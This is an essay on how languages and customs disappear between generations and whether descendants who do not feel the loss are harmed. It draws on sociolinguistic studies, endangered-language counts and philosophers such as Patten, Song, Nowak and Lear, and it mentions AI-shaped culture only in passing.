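# Language and cultural loss that later generations do not feel, and what it suggests about culture shaped by AI

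## How languages and customs disappear between generations

Language shift occurs when a community moves from one language to another, usually over two to four generations. Customs often disappear along with the language. Sociologists call this cultural assimilation, in which a group adopts another group's customs, language and outlook and gives up its own. The people who live through the change often grieve over it. Their great-grandchildren may not notice that anything is missing, and people disagree about whether such a loss harms anyone.

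The family of Sophia Smith Galer, a British journalist, lost a language between generations in North London. Her grandmother came from a mountain village in northern Italy and spoke what the family called *dialët*. *What we lose when a language dies* (Gallagher, 2026) describes it as a rare variety of Italian from high in the Apennines. *Tongue-tied no more* (Davidson, 2026) more precisely places it within Emilian, one of about thirty languages, as distinct from dialects of Italian, that survive in pockets of the peninsula. The grandmother spoke it with Smith Galer's mother, but the family's use of it ended with them. In *A book about linguicide*, Smith Galer writes that she can understand *dialët* but cannot speak it, and that as her grandmother lay dying she realised the language was disappearing too.

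The household kept standard Italian alongside English but dropped the language that wasn't supported by any school, newspaper or government.

### How transmission stops

Speakers of a small language mostly learn a bigger one for ordinary reasons, such as work, school and dealings with officials. They don't have to give up their first language to do this, since people can live with two languages indefinitely. The loss begins when parents use only the second language with their children. Ethnologue, the most widely used catalogue of the world's languages, describes this as the turning point in *Endangered Languages*. Harris, writing about immigrant languages in the United States and Israel, finds that negative attitudes to the mother tongue hasten the shift.

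Advice from schools also contributes to language loss. *Arabic as a home language in Sweden* (Bohnacker and Haddad, 2025) cites studies from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands in which teachers routinely told immigrant parents to speak the majority language at home. A parent who hears this seems to face a choice between the family's language and the child's prospects. According to Bohnacker and Haddad, research supports neither the advice nor the idea that parents have to choose. But parents want their children to do well, so they often follow the advice.

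The bilingual generation is therefore the decisive one. Harris describes parents who are fully at ease in both languages and could pass on either, but who come to feel more at home in the new one and pass it on to their children as a mother tongue.

Children may shift to the majority language even when their parents want to pass on the old one. Bohnacker and Haddad surveyed the parents of 100 Arabic-speaking children aged four to seven in Sweden, and went back to ten of the families two years later. Conditions for keeping Arabic are very good there. The state pays for lessons in the home language, 66 percent of the pupils entitled to Arabic lessons take them, and schools generally told these parents to speak as much Arabic as possible. The parents rated Arabic and Swedish as equally important and spoke mostly Arabic to their children. Even so, the use of Swedish grew in many of the homes,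 because the children brought it back from preschool, spoke it with their siblings and watched it on screens. The researchers recruited families through schools, cultural associations and personal contacts, so the sample may well lean towards parents who care about Arabic, which would make the shift to Swedish more striking.

A common result is that parents speak the old language and their children understand it but answer in the new one. This causes no problem at the time, but children who only listen to the old language grow into adults who cannot easily speak it to a baby. The next generation learns only the names of some dishes, an endearment or two, and perhaps a prayer, without anyone having to decide that the language should end.

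Linguists long left out of their studies people whose ability falls between that of a fluent speaker and that of a grandchild who knows a few words. From the 1960s, the American linguist Nancy Dorian studied the Gaelic of fishing communities in East Sutherland, on the northeast coast of Scotland. English was already replacing it, though she still found more than two hundred speakers. She recorded the most fluent speakers and also less able ones, whom she named "semi-speakers" in 1973. A semi-speaker can hold a conversation in the language, but with gaps and simplified grammar that fluent speakers notice. Dorian's tests confirmed neighbours' opinions about who was a semi-speaker. Someone like Smith Galer, who follows the talk but does not join in, is a step further from fluency. Dorian (2012) later wrote that the fishing dialects of this coast and of Easter Ross, to its south, "will never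 be heard again as everyday mother-tongue speech forms."

### The three-generation pattern

Linguists usually associate the pattern in which immigrants have bilingual children and monolingual grandchildren with the American sociolinguist Joshua Fishman. *American Immigrant Groups*, a 1965 essay by Nahirny and Fishman, covers customs as well as language and describes what each generation feels.

The immigrant fathers in the essay (which covers only fathers, sons and grandsons) came mostly from villages. They were attached to the speech, songs and festivals of one particular place, and many hardly thought of themselves as Italians or Norwegians. They founded clubs by village and district, such as the Norwegian *bygdelags*, where people could keep sharing memories of the place they came from. A son who had never lived in the village could learn to admire fjords or Lithuanian forests in general,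 but he could not inherit the memories that had made the old customs matter to his father.

In this account, the sons suffered most. Many felt ashamed of the customs and the language, and sometimes of their parents, and some strongly opposed teaching the language to their own children. Their shame kept them acutely aware of where they came from, whereas their fathers had taken it for granted. The grandsons did not feel this pain. They "neither sought to disavow nor rushed to embrace their ethnic past", and the ancestral language had become just another school subject. They might learn about their heritage and, within reason, appreciate it without it affecting whom they married or how they spent their days.

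Nahirny and Fishman argued against a popular view of their time, that the third generation returns to what the second threw away. Their essay is an interpretation and gives no rates. Its account of the sons' inner life relies heavily on what American Jewish intellectuals wrote about themselves, and intellectuals who contribute to symposia on their own identity are not a typical sample. Surveys are needed to tell whether grandchildren and great-grandchildren really are so untroubled. But the essay clearly describes what an unfelt loss would look like, in which people neither notice nor mind what they lack.

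The three-generation pattern is only a rough timetable. Bohnacker and Haddad point out that language shift can take more or fewer generations, and that families don't always divide neatly into generations. A child who immigrates at six and goes to school in the new language falls between the first generation and the second. A parent who marries a newcomer brings the old language back into the home. Davidson, drawing on Smith Galer's book, reports that more than half of some 5,000 children of immigrants studied in South Florida and Southern California about twenty years ago had lost their heritage language, the language of their forebears, by the second generation. The direction of the shift is more predictable than its speed. A 2026 review, *Ethnic minorities' language attitudes toward heritage dialects and official standard languages*, found older people keeping to the heritage language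 and younger ones moving to the standard in groups as different as Greek Americans, Chinese households in Italy and the Kui of Thailand, a minority in their own country.

### Gradual and abrupt shift, families and languages

In a gradual language shift, nearly everyone is bilingual during the transition, whereas in an abrupt one, older people speak only the old language and younger people only the new. Some of the immigrant families that Nahirny and Fishman describe came close to an abrupt shift. By the time the sons were adolescents, the household had split into two language groups by age.

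After an abrupt language shift, a grandmother and her grandchild cannot talk to each other, which is clearly a harm. It is harder to say whether a perfectly gradual shift harms anyone, because the language still disappears but everyone can talk to everyone they know at every stage.

A family can also lose a language that is in no danger. Bohnacker and Haddad estimate that 715,000 people in Sweden speak Arabic natively. If all their grandchildren spoke only Swedish, Arabic would still be spoken elsewhere, and the grandchildren could learn it by taking a course or moving to Beirut. After language death, when no one speaks a language any longer, people can learn it only from recordings and notes, if any exist. Ubykh, a language whose last speakers lived in Turkey, reached that point in 1992 when Tevfik Esenç died. Gallagher quotes from his final tape recording: "The Ubykh language ends here."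 Many communities dislike the words "death" and "extinction" and call such languages dormant or sleeping, since people sometimes revive them.

Some languages disappear without any generation giving them up for another. Latin turned into French, Italian and Spanish over centuries in which every child understood its parents.

### How many languages are disappearing

Catalogues of endangered languages grade the danger to a language by the age of its youngest speakers. If children still learn the language from their parents, it is graded safe or vulnerable. If the youngest speakers are adults of childbearing age, parents are no longer passing it on, and the later grades apply as these speakers become grandparents and then die.

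Boissonneault and Hammarström (2026), in *What do we know about the language extinction rate?*, used the main catalogues to count languages that are no longer passed on to children. Of the 7,159 living languages in the 2025 edition of Ethnologue, 1,164, or about 16 percent, are in this group. UNESCO's 2010 atlas lists 1,663 such languages, about 24 percent of those known at the time. Press reports often give a larger number, such as the 3,193 endangered languages in Study International's *11 severely endangered languages in the world*, but that total must include many languages that some parents still teach their children. Ethnologue also defines "living" broadly, including languages that no one speaks as a first language if a community still identifies with them, according to Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026).

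The best-known statistic in this field, that a language dies every two weeks, is probably too high. Boissonneault and Hammarström trace it to the linguist Michael Krauss, who guessed in 1992 that children were no longer learning half of the world's 6,000 languages and that these might vanish within a century. Regional counts suggested a half, while a global catalogue suggested a fifth at most, and Krauss chose the half after consulting two colleagues. In 2000 David Crystal divided Krauss's 3,000 languages by a hundred years, as an illustration, and got one every two weeks.

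Researchers who count recorded disappearances get far lower rates, about four languages a year in one catalogue and nine in another. Nobody knows the current rate, but these figures are probably too low, because a language that vanished before any linguist listed it is never counted, and news of a last speaker's death can take decades to reach researchers. Ethnologue's speaker estimates date from before 2010 for more than half of its languages.

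Forecasts of language loss are worse than the losses recorded so far. *The Scientific and Cultural Cost of Convenience Sampling*, a 2025 paper on research into how children learn language, cites a projection in which 1,500 languages disappear if no one acts, and an average of 72 a year lose their last child speakers. Ethnologue has not yet recorded losses at that rate. It listed 1,192 languages without child learners in 2014 and slightly fewer in 2025, as some of them lost their last speakers, although the number that only some families pass on has grown substantially. For Canada, Boissonneault, Tallman and colleagues (2025) modelled 27 languages in *Projected speaker numbers and dormancy risks of Canada’s Indigenous languages* and found that 16 could lose more than 90 percent of their speakers between 2001 and 2101.

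### The shifting baseline

The most useful explanation for why grief fades while the loss stays the same size comes from fisheries science. In a 1995 paper, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the marine biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and measures decline from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and treats that as normal, so each generation sees only a modest part of the total decline. Pauly wanted his colleagues to take old anecdotes seriously, such as one about a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the waters between Denmark and Sweden.

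Suppose a family's old language makes up all the talk in a grandmother's childhood home, half in her daughter's, a tenth in her granddaughter's and none in her great-grandchild's. The grandmother sees the language almost disappear within her lifetime. Her daughter grew up with half as much of it, so she has less to miss, and the granddaughter has less still. The great-grandchild sees no change since their own childhood, even though the loss since the grandmother's childhood is complete.

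Michael Thompson, the last fluent speaker of the Ditidaht language of Vancouver Island, died on July 13, 2026, aged 93. In O'Malley (2026), *Passing of sole fluent Ditidaht speaker leaves void in Nuu-chah-nulth language*, Bernice Touchie says the children and grandchildren will not hear the everyday language, with its pronunciation and accent, or see the body language that went with it. She can describe these losses because she knows what fluent speech was like, but a child born this year will have to rely on her description.

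The Max Planck Society's *The lost golden age of language diversity* (2026) describes a study in *Science* that estimated how many languages people spoke over the past 12,000 years. The researchers combined the typical size of language groups in 171 hunter-gatherer and fisher societies with estimates of ancient population, then simulated thousands of possible paths from then to now. The number of languages typically peaked between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago. KSL's *Study documents a precipitous decline in the number of languages* puts the peak at 30,000 to perhaps more than 75,000, compared with about 7,500 today. These are model estimates, and some of those languages will have changed into others, as Latin did. Still, if the estimates are even roughly right, most of the world's languages were gone before anyone tried to count them, and hardly anyone alive knows about the loss or feels it.

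Language loss differs from the fisheries case in one respect. The scientists Pauly described were mistaken about the past, and better records would correct their mistake. A great-grandchild may know that the family once spoke Emilian and still not feel deprived. Telling people what their ancestors had does not necessarily make them regret the loss, and it is not obvious that it should.

### Is anyone harmed once no one minds?

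The usual starting point is the comparative account of harm, which holds that an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, even if they are no worse off than before. A child whose parents squandered an inheritance before the birth never had the money or saw it spent, but may still be worse off than if the parents had kept it.

With a lost language it is much less clear who is worse off, or whether anyone is. People now ask the same about writing and customs that grow more alike as AI systems come to mediate them, since those who grow up afterwards may have nothing else to compare them with. There are four main answers:

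- No one is harmed, because descendants who have a full language and a full life of their own are not worse off for lacking another.
- The last speakers and the dead are harmed, because something they cared about and tried to hand on came to nothing.
- The descendants are harmed, because a person can be worse off without knowing it.
- No person is harmed, but something of value has gone out of the world, and that is reason enough for regret.

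## The view that no one is harmed

In 1992 the journal *Language* published essays in which Ken Hale, Michael Krauss and colleagues compared the loss of languages to the loss of species and urged linguists to act. Peter Ladefoged, a phonetician who had been working in Africa, replied in *Another view of endangered languages* (1992) that many responsible linguists disagreed. One of his examples was Tanzania. The country was striving for unity, and people there saw the spread of Swahili as a major force for it and tribalism as a threat. He thought a foreign linguist who even seemed to be helping tribalism survive would not be acting responsibly.

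Ladefoged also described a father in Kenya who spoke Dahalo, a language with a few hundred speakers. Ladefoged asked him whether his teenage sons spoke it too. The man said they could understand it but spoke only Swahili. He smiled as he said it, and he was proud that his sons had been to school and knew things he did not. Ladefoged did not feel entitled to tell him he was wrong.

Most writing about language loss begins with someone grieving. But the Dahalo father, whose children did not speak his language, seemed pleased with how things had turned out.

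Nancy Dorian, who had studied the Gaelic of East Sutherland, replied in 1993. She did not accept that a linguist could stay neutral, since fieldwork on a small language has political overtones whatever the fieldworker intends. She also thought the father's contentment came too early to settle the matter. Parents are often glad to give up a low-status language, but their descendants, who already have schooling and jobs, may wish someone had kept it. *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* (Davis, 2026) quotes a similar point that the linguist David Crystal made in 2000. Crystal wanted communities that look down on their own language to think about their descendants, "who will not be in any position to choose."

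Both sides of this exchange rely on how people feel, which is uncertain evidence of harm. People are sometimes glad about things that made them worse off, and they sometimes regret things that did them no harm. The stronger arguments that no one is harmed are about what the speakers gained and what their descendants still have.

### Shift as adaptation

Salikoko Mufwene (1998), in *The Ecology of Language*, complained that linguists worried a great deal about losing diversity, the raw material of their profession, and very little about what speakers gain or lose by changing language. In *Language Endangerment*, he named Ladefoged as an exception. Writing to an email list for linguists in December 2000, Mufwene wondered whether his colleagues could think of speakers "as human beings needing to survive rather than as sources of information." He added that he was writing as someone affected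 by globalization.

Mufwene compares a language to a symbiotic organism whose hosts are its speakers. In his account, speakers adapt to the economy around them and use a language less when it no longer helps them make a living. He thinks that pride, prestige and literacy explain much less than linguists suppose. Irish had a rich literature throughout, but its speakers began to shift to English in the seventeenth century, long after English rule began. The shift became pronounced only in the nineteenth century, as the economy drew them in.

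He also made a larger comparison, between Africa and other places Europeans colonized. European colonists despised local languages almost everywhere, but European languages have displaced them mainly in the Americas, Australia and New Zealand. In South Africa and Zimbabwe, where Europeans also settled, the settlers refused to assimilate Africans or to let them fully into the same economy. Most Africans therefore had little reason to speak the settlers' languages at home, and the African languages survived.

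He found the same thing on a small scale on the American coast. Gullah, the speech of African Americans on the Sea Islands of South Carolina, is heavily stigmatized but surviving, because the affluent, mostly white newcomers live apart from its speakers. The English dialect of Ocracoke, an island off North Carolina, is in danger because its white speakers mix and intermarry with richer people from the mainland.

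If Mufwene is right, a language can survive because its speakers are poor or because their neighbours shut them out, and nobody would recommend segregation to save Gullah. The linguist John McWhorter generalises the point in an essay excerpted in The Forward's *McWhorter Questions Efforts To Save Dying Languages*, calling language death "a symptom of people coming together."

People who adapt can still be harmed, though. A family that sells its house to pay a hospital bill may be making the best choice it has, but it is still worse off than if no one had fallen ill. Mufwene doesn't deny this. He asks why linguists try to change the victims' behaviour instead of looking at the victimizers and the economic conditions they created.

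On the comparative account of harm, whether a language shift harms anyone depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a family in an English-speaking economy stops speaking its old language and speaks only English. It is probably better off than if it spoke only the old language. It may be worse off than if it could have earned a living in the old language, but in that case the change in the economy caused the harm, and the language shift followed from it.

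This view is hardest to defend when a family that lost its language is compared with one that learned English and kept the old language as well. The Dahalo father's sons gained from knowing Swahili and going to school, but it is hard to see what they gained from being unable to speak Dahalo.

Defenders of the view can reply that keeping two languages takes time and resources. Davis points out that parents have to commit to using the language regularly, schools have to train teachers and produce materials, and children spend hours on the language that they could spend on something else. There is evidence that bilingual people have some cognitive advantages, but any second language would bring those, and Davis suspects that a musical instrument or regular exercise might do as much good.

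This reply is weak when applied to parents who already speak the language well and only have to keep using it at home, but much stronger when applied to a great-grandchild who would have to learn it from scratch in a classroom.

### What a language is for

In *Romancing the Tongue*, a post on his blog Pandaemonium, the British writer Kenan Malik goes further than Mufwene. He starts with Ayapaneco, a Mexican language whose last two speakers, according to press reports at the time, refused to talk to each other. Malik is happy for linguists to record all they can of it. But he argues that the point of a language is communication, so a language that no one wants to speak is already dead, and the two men do no wrong by staying silent. He adds that a language with one speaker, or even a few hundred, is no language at all and is more like a child's secret code.

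That last claim is too strong. A few hundred people who live near one another can use their language for everything neighbours talk about. Mufwene points out that very small languages have thrived in rural Africa for as long as economic and political conditions did not become unfavourable to their speakers.

Malik has a better argument about motives. He accepts that some governments suppress languages, citing Turkey's treatment of Kurdish, but says most languages die because their speakers want a better life and see English, French or Spanish as a way to get one. He criticizes outsiders who want them to keep local ways of life, which he calls "often simply degrading and backbreaking." He offers no figures for how many languages die in this way, and choice is hard to separate from suppression where schools and courts use only the bigger language.

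Malik also argues that individuals have a right to speak whatever language they like, but that no one else has to listen or pay for the language's upkeep. Someone could agree with this and still think that the speakers of a dying language are harmed. *Language Loss and Injustice* (Song 2022) attributes roughly that position to the political theorist Huw Lewis. Lewis accepts that speakers may suffer seriously when their language dies, but he rejects a right to its survival because such a right would tie other speakers and their children to the language whatever they wanted. Much of the case against preserving languages likewise shows that there may be no duty to prevent the loss, not that the loss harms no one.

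People who think that descendants do lose something often argue that each language carries its own view of the world. Malik traces this belief back to the German Romantic writer Johann Gottfried von Herder, and forward from Herder to nineteenth-century ideas about race. This history is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

McWhorter objects to the belief itself, which he calls "fragile." He argues that new languages arise when groups of people live apart for long enough, whatever their cultures are like. Experiments give him some support. Davis describes one that relied on Russian having separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue. Subjects had to pick which of two blue squares matched a third. Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster on average when the non-matching square fell on the other side of the boundary between the two words, and English speakers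 showed no such difference. If a native language affects thought only this much, a grandchild who grows up with a different one has not lost a way of seeing the world. Davis thinks the question is still partly open because no one has found a way to detect a worldview apart from what people say, which itself depends on language.

The philosopher Nikhil Krishnan reviewed Smith Galer's book in the *New Yorker* in July 2026, under the title "Sometimes It's O.K. to Let a Language Die." In the passages that Davis quotes, Krishnan says that languages preserve mistakes and hierarchies along with knowledge, for instance in honorifics that mark caste. He also describes how France turned peasants who spoke Occitan, Breton or Basque into speakers of French. He acknowledges the violence and humiliation, but says that afterwards a farmer from Brittany and a lawyer from Provence could read the same newspaper,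 sit on the same jury and vote in the same election.

Their descendants benefit from this every day, and few of them would give it up. That benefit does not help a child whom a teacher shamed for speaking Breton. A large gain to later generations may outweigh the harm to that child, but the child was still harmed.

### The argument from contexts of choice

Political philosophers have a more general argument for the view, which grew out of a defence of minority cultures. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka asked why liberals, who care about individual freedom, should care whether a culture survives. He answered that people can choose how to live only if they have options that mean something to them, and that their culture provides these. They learn from it what a priest, a fisherman or a good daughter does, and why anyone might want to be one. Kymlicka calls this a context of choice. When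 a culture decays, its members have fewer meaningful options and less to judge them by. Song extends the argument from culture in general to language.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal and political philosopher, objected in 1992. He agreed that people need cultural materials, such as stories, roles and beliefs, to make sense of their choices, but denied that these have to come from one culture, let alone their ancestors' culture. He defended what he called the cosmopolitan alternative, in which people take ideas and customs from many traditions without belonging wholly to any of them. If people who lose one culture can draw on enough materials from another, the loss may not be a matter of justice.

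In *Political Theory and Language Policy*, Alan Patten (2001) applied similar reasoning to languages that decline slowly. If a language is so reduced that it no longer offers a context of choice, only people who speak nothing else are left without one, because bilingual speakers can find their options in the other language. There will be few such people, because the attraction of the other language, which caused the decline, also led nearly everyone to learn it.

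Combined with the comparative account of harm, these ideas give the following argument:

1. An event harms a person only if it leaves that person worse off than he or she would otherwise have been.
2. A language makes a person's life go better by giving access to a context of choice.
3. Any language with a rich enough culture can do this, whether or not the person's forebears spoke it.
4. In a gradual shift, everyone speaks at least one such language at every stage.
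5. Therefore a gradual shift leaves no one without a context of choice.
6. Therefore a gradual shift leaves no one worse off, and so it harms no one.

Statement 5 follows from the premises, but statement 6 needs further assumptions. A person can have enough options and still have fewer, or worse ones, than they would otherwise have had. Smith Galer has a full context of choice in English, but she might have had a richer one if she also spoke her grandmother's Emilian. To reach statement 6, a defender would have to add that a second context of choice does little for someone who already has one, or that the benefit isn't worth the time it takes. That may well be true of many people, but it is a claim about how their lives go, and the argument includes no evidence for it. Patten was asking what governments should do about language, and for that purpose it may be enough that every citizen has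 an adequate range of options.

Premise 2 is also incomplete if it is meant to cover everything a language does for people. A woman may value Emilian because she speaks it with her mother, and having equally good options in English does not replace that. People also get some of their self-respect from the standing of their language. Song reports that Patten thinks the damage to self-respect may be too slight to justify state action, especially if the person is doing well in other ways. But a slight harm is still a harm, so this reply supports a weaker conclusion than statement 6.

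### Abrupt shifts and the cost of changing language

Song, a political philosopher, makes two replies to Patten. One is that real language shifts are often abrupt, so premise 4 is false of them. Song's main example comes from Myung-sup Byun's study of Koreans who went to work on sugar plantations in Hawaii from 1902. Most were poor and many could not read. They had trouble understanding English at work, and no institution helped them learn it. They told their children how important English was, partly because of their own bitter experience without it. The children agreed, saw little practical use for Korean, and grew up speaking only English.

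The parents kept their Korean, but they lost the chance to speak it fully with their children. They also remained shut out of much of the society around them. Song calls this linguistic isolation and illustrates it with an imaginary Japanese woman who has married a Frenchman and lives in Brussels. She follows about 40 percent of what the family says at dinner, often leaves the table early to sit alone, and finds fewer and fewer things she can do in the city. Her relatives come to regard this as normal. She lacks an adequate context of choice where she lives.

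It is less clear how common such cases are. Song cites only one earlier paper for the claim that many shifts are abrupt. The families that Bohnacker and Haddad followed in Sweden were moving towards Swedish much more gradually, and Dorian's semi-speakers could still talk with their elders in imperfect Gaelic. Many shifts probably fall between Patten's imaginary case and the Hawaiian plantations.

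Social class seems to matter a good deal. A second wave of Koreans, who reached Hawaii after the Second World War, included doctors, officials and businessmen who had studied English before they left and soon became proficient. The plantation workers might have done much better if someone had taught them English, even if their children had still given up Korean. To that extent, their isolation supports offering English lessons as much as it supports keeping the old language.

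Song's other reply is that changing language is a burden. Even a bilingual speaker who now has plenty of options had to work to get them. Learning a language well enough to live in it takes years, and some people don't have the time or can't manage the effort. Kymlicka had already argued that people who leave their own culture give up something they are entitled to, and that although a few may choose to do so, no one can reasonably expect it of everyone. Song applies this to language, arguing that if only the minority has to change language, it bears a burden the majority doesn't, even when every individual choice along the way was sensible. Song later developed this into an account of unjust social structures in *Structural linguistic injustice* (2023).

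This is a good but limited reply to Patten. It applies to gradual shifts as well as abrupt ones, but the burden falls mainly on the people who have to learn the new language as a second one. Their grandchildren learn it from their own parents as a first language.

### The generation in between and the descendants

The argument is therefore weakest for the people who live through the change. Some of them never learn the new language well enough to use it freely. Others learn it but then can't talk easily with their parents, or have children who answer them in a language they are less comfortable using. Even in the smoothest gradual shift, a bilingual woman has fewer people to speak the old language with each year, so she may be worse off even if she has every option she needs.

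It is much harder to say what a great-grandchild who has spoken only the new language since birth could complain about. Such a person can talk to every living member of the family, has a full context of choice, and never went through the difficulty of changing languages. Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher sympathetic to communities that want their culture to last, pointed out that Kymlicka's argument gives reasons to help people who now find themselves in a culture under pressure, but does not justify measures to keep that culture going through indefinite future generations. Taylor meant this as a criticism of Kymlicka, but it also means that anyone who thinks the great-grandchild has lost out needs to appeal to something other than a context of choice.

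Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, is one such descendant. Six of his eight great-grandparents were native Yiddish speakers, and Yiddish was probably the language of most of his ancestors for several hundred years. No one taught it to him, and he doesn't regret that. He spent half of each day at his Jewish day school on religious study and Hebrew, and he has enjoyed knowing Hebrew ever since. He guesses that few of his ancestors would have been disappointed that he spoke no Yiddish, and that some would have been pleased that he knew Hebrew.

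Davis says his case is unusual. Yiddish speakers did not treat their language as a mark of culture until the middle of the nineteenth century, and Hebrew gave him another link with the same ancestors. A descendant of Dahalo speakers who knows only Swahili may have no such substitute. Still, if Davis is right about his forebears, it is hard to name anyone who is worse off because he doesn't speak Yiddish. The most likely person is Davis himself, who might have enjoyed Yiddish as much as he has enjoyed Hebrew but can't compare the two.

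## The view that the last speakers and the dead are harmed

Nowak (2019), in *Language Loss and Illocutionary Silencing*, argues that the end of a language harms even speakers who are fluent in the new one, because they could do some things only in the old language and only with people who understood it. Patten's reasoning implies that these speakers lose little.

### What speakers can no longer do

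The argument is about speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising, refusing and joking. It doesn't depend on each language carrying its own view of the world, an idea that Nowak rejects in *Multiculturalism, Autonomy, and Language Preservation*. A bilingual person might well be able to express all the same content in either language, but people also do things through how they word it, and the wording is often lost in translation.

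Insults show this clearly. "German" and the old slur "Boche" refer to the same people and, on a view Nowak finds attractive, even have the same meaning. The slur is insulting because of who has used it and what they thought of Germans, and anyone who knows the word well knows roughly that history. A slur in another language has a different history, so it is a slightly different insult. Nowak grants that nobody needs to mourn a slur, but expressions that people treasure also depend on their history in this way.

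In José Hernández's poem *Martín Fierro* (1872), the hero boasts that he is a *toro*, a bull, in his own herd and a *torazo*, a great big bull, in someone else's. One English translation has "a braver bull", which keeps the boast but drops the increase in size. English speakers can express that increase with other words, but English has no ending that does it as *-azo* does.

Pushkin uses a different feature of Russian in *Eugene Onegin*, where Tatiana begins her love letter with the polite word for "you" and switches partway through to the intimate one. French can reproduce this with *vous* and *tu*. Two English translators used a single "thine" and then went back to "you". A footnote can explain the switch to English readers, but it does little to reproduce the effect. Nowak also gives more ordinary examples. A London advertising firm promoted a chicken sandwich with a pun on "fillet" and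 "fill it", which baffles Americans because they pronounce "fillet" to rhyme with "ballet".

The argument next relies on the philosopher J. L. Austin's claim that a speech act needs uptake, meaning that hearers have to recognise what the speaker is doing. Rae Langton and Jennifer Hornsby later used this condition to argue that pornography can silence women. On their account, if a man has learned not to hear "no" as a refusal, a woman can say the word and still fail to refuse. Philosophers disagree about how much uptake an act requires, since a lie is still a lie when nobody spots it. Nowak's argument requires only that recognition be possible.

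The last speaker of a language has no one left who can understand what he says in it. Amadeo García García is the last speaker of Taushiro, a language of the Peruvian Amazon. He can pronounce any sentence he likes, but nobody else can tell whether he has chosen a solemn word or a comic one. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Nowak compares people in his position to musicians whose instrument no one else can hear. Nowak also imagines Pushkin among the last speakers of Russian. Pushkin could still have ordered dinner and argued about politics in French, but no one would have understood what he was doing in his poems.

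Many failures of uptake are trivial, so Nowak has to explain why this one matters morally. The main reason Nowak gives is that people use their choice of words to show who they are, which groups they belong to and how they regard the person they are talking to. For example, friends who want to hear about a job interview ask for the exact words. Someone whose listeners miss all this has lost control over an important part of how others see them.

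Nowak also thinks the loss is unfair, and illustrates this with two cases from the philosopher Ishani Maitra. In one, a dinner guest refuses more food, but the hostess takes this for politeness and keeps serving. In the other, a Black student offers a counterexample in a philosophy class, but the teacher, who expects little of him, doesn't recognise it as one until a white student repeats it. The guest is misunderstood only at that dinner, while the student is misunderstood in class after class because of a group he did not choose to join. Last speakers are more like the student, because nobody chooses a native language and languages rarely disappear under just conditions.

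The harm is probably smaller for some last speakers than this suggests. Nowak describes the interest at stake as having at least one community where a person can speak with a native voice. A woman who grew up speaking Emilian and English equally well still has such a community after the last of her Emilian-speaking relatives dies, though she may very much miss the jokes that only they would have understood. An Emilian speaker who learned English at forty may have no such community left.

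### Whether this is really silencing

Søgaard (2024), in *What is lost when a language dies?*, replies that two of Nowak's premises lack empirical support, namely that illocutionary force depends on cultural knowledge and that it depends on language. Illocutionary force is what makes an utterance a promise rather than, for example, a question or a threat. Søgaard cites studies of emoticons, of politeness conveyed without words and of how deaf children communicate outside language. People can thank, warn or refuse with a gesture, and can often do so with strangers whose culture they know nothing about.

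This isn't a serious problem for Nowak, who says that last speakers who know another language can still thank, warn, refuse and perform all the other general types of speech act. They lose a large number of very specific ones. A man can refuse by shaking his head, but he can't make the *torazo* boast that way. So Nowak doesn't need the premise that force depends on language.

The premise about cultural knowledge is harder to give up, because nobody can recognise the specific acts without knowing a good deal about the words. A critic could say that the gaucho is performing one ordinary act, boasting, in an unusual style, and that the supposedly specific acts are not separate ones. An anonymous referee raised the related worry that the wording might change only the effect on the listener. Nowak answers that a competent listener recognises that the speaker chose the word deliberately, whether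 or not it has any further effect, and that uptake consists of recognising an intention of this kind.

If Søgaard is right about how to count acts, "silencing" is too strong a word, and the comparison with a woman whose refusal goes unheard no longer works. But most of the loss remains, because the storyteller who finds that a story "isn't quite the same in English" has still lost something she could do before. Søgaard also thinks the death of a language matters, but because something that evolved over hundreds of generations has gone for good, not because of its effect on individual speakers.

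### The Crow after the buffalo

Jonathan Lear, an American philosopher and psychoanalyst, made a similar argument about a whole way of life in *Radical Hope* (2006). He wrote about the Crow, a people of what is now Montana who lived by hunting buffalo and fought other tribes to keep their hunting grounds. In the 1880s they moved onto a reservation under pressure from the US government, and both the hunting and the fighting ended.

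In 1927 Plenty Coups, a Crow chief then in his eighties, told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman. He spoke freely about his early years but said almost nothing about life on the reservation. Plenty Coups said that Linderman already knew that part, having seen it for himself. The Christian Century quotes his description of the time after the buffalo went away: "After this nothing happened. There was little singing anywhere."

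In fact a great deal happened. Plenty Coups became a farmer, led delegations to Washington and helped the Crow keep control of a large territory. His remark could simply express grief or depression, but Lear set that reading aside to ask what it would mean for the remark to be literally true.

Charles Taylor, who had criticised Kymlicka's argument about cultural survival, reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in *A Different Kind of Courage* (Taylor, 2007). He explains that Lear's answer depends on a practice the Crow called counting coup. A warrior would plant a stick in the ground in front of the enemy to mark a line, then defend it or die. This made rivals recognise a boundary, which mattered greatly to the Crow because their territory moved with the herds. They gave their highest honours to men who had done it many times.

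Lear compares two ways in which someone might be unable to order a buffalo burger. In one, the waiter explains that the last buffalo is dead, so the customer has tried to order and failed. In the other, restaurants have disappeared, and nothing anyone says or does would count as ordering. In Lear's view, the Crow were in the second position. A warrior could defy a ban on counting coup and take the punishment, but once there was no more war between the tribes, nothing he did would be counting coup. He could still push a stick into the ground, but Lear says it would have been only "a somewhat pathetic expression of nostalgia."

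García can still say the words of a joke in Taushiro, just as a Crow man could still plant a stick, but whether the words counted as a joke, or the planting as a coup, depended on other people. Both men would have lost something even if they felt cheerful about it.

The Crow, however, lost far more than García did, or than most families do when they change language. Taylor asks readers to imagine a violinist in a world where classical music has come to an end. She has suffered a hard blow, but she can still marry, earn money or join a church, because her success in these things never depended on the violin. A Crow warrior had no such separate life. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow in the early twentieth century, found that war shaped every part of Crow life. Children of both sexes got their names from famous men's exploits, women took honour from their husbands' deeds,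 and people prayed mostly about war. One Crow woman said she was trying to live a life she did not understand. Sophia Smith Galer's grandmother missed her village, but she could still cook, pray and bring up a family in London.

### What critics say about Lear's reading

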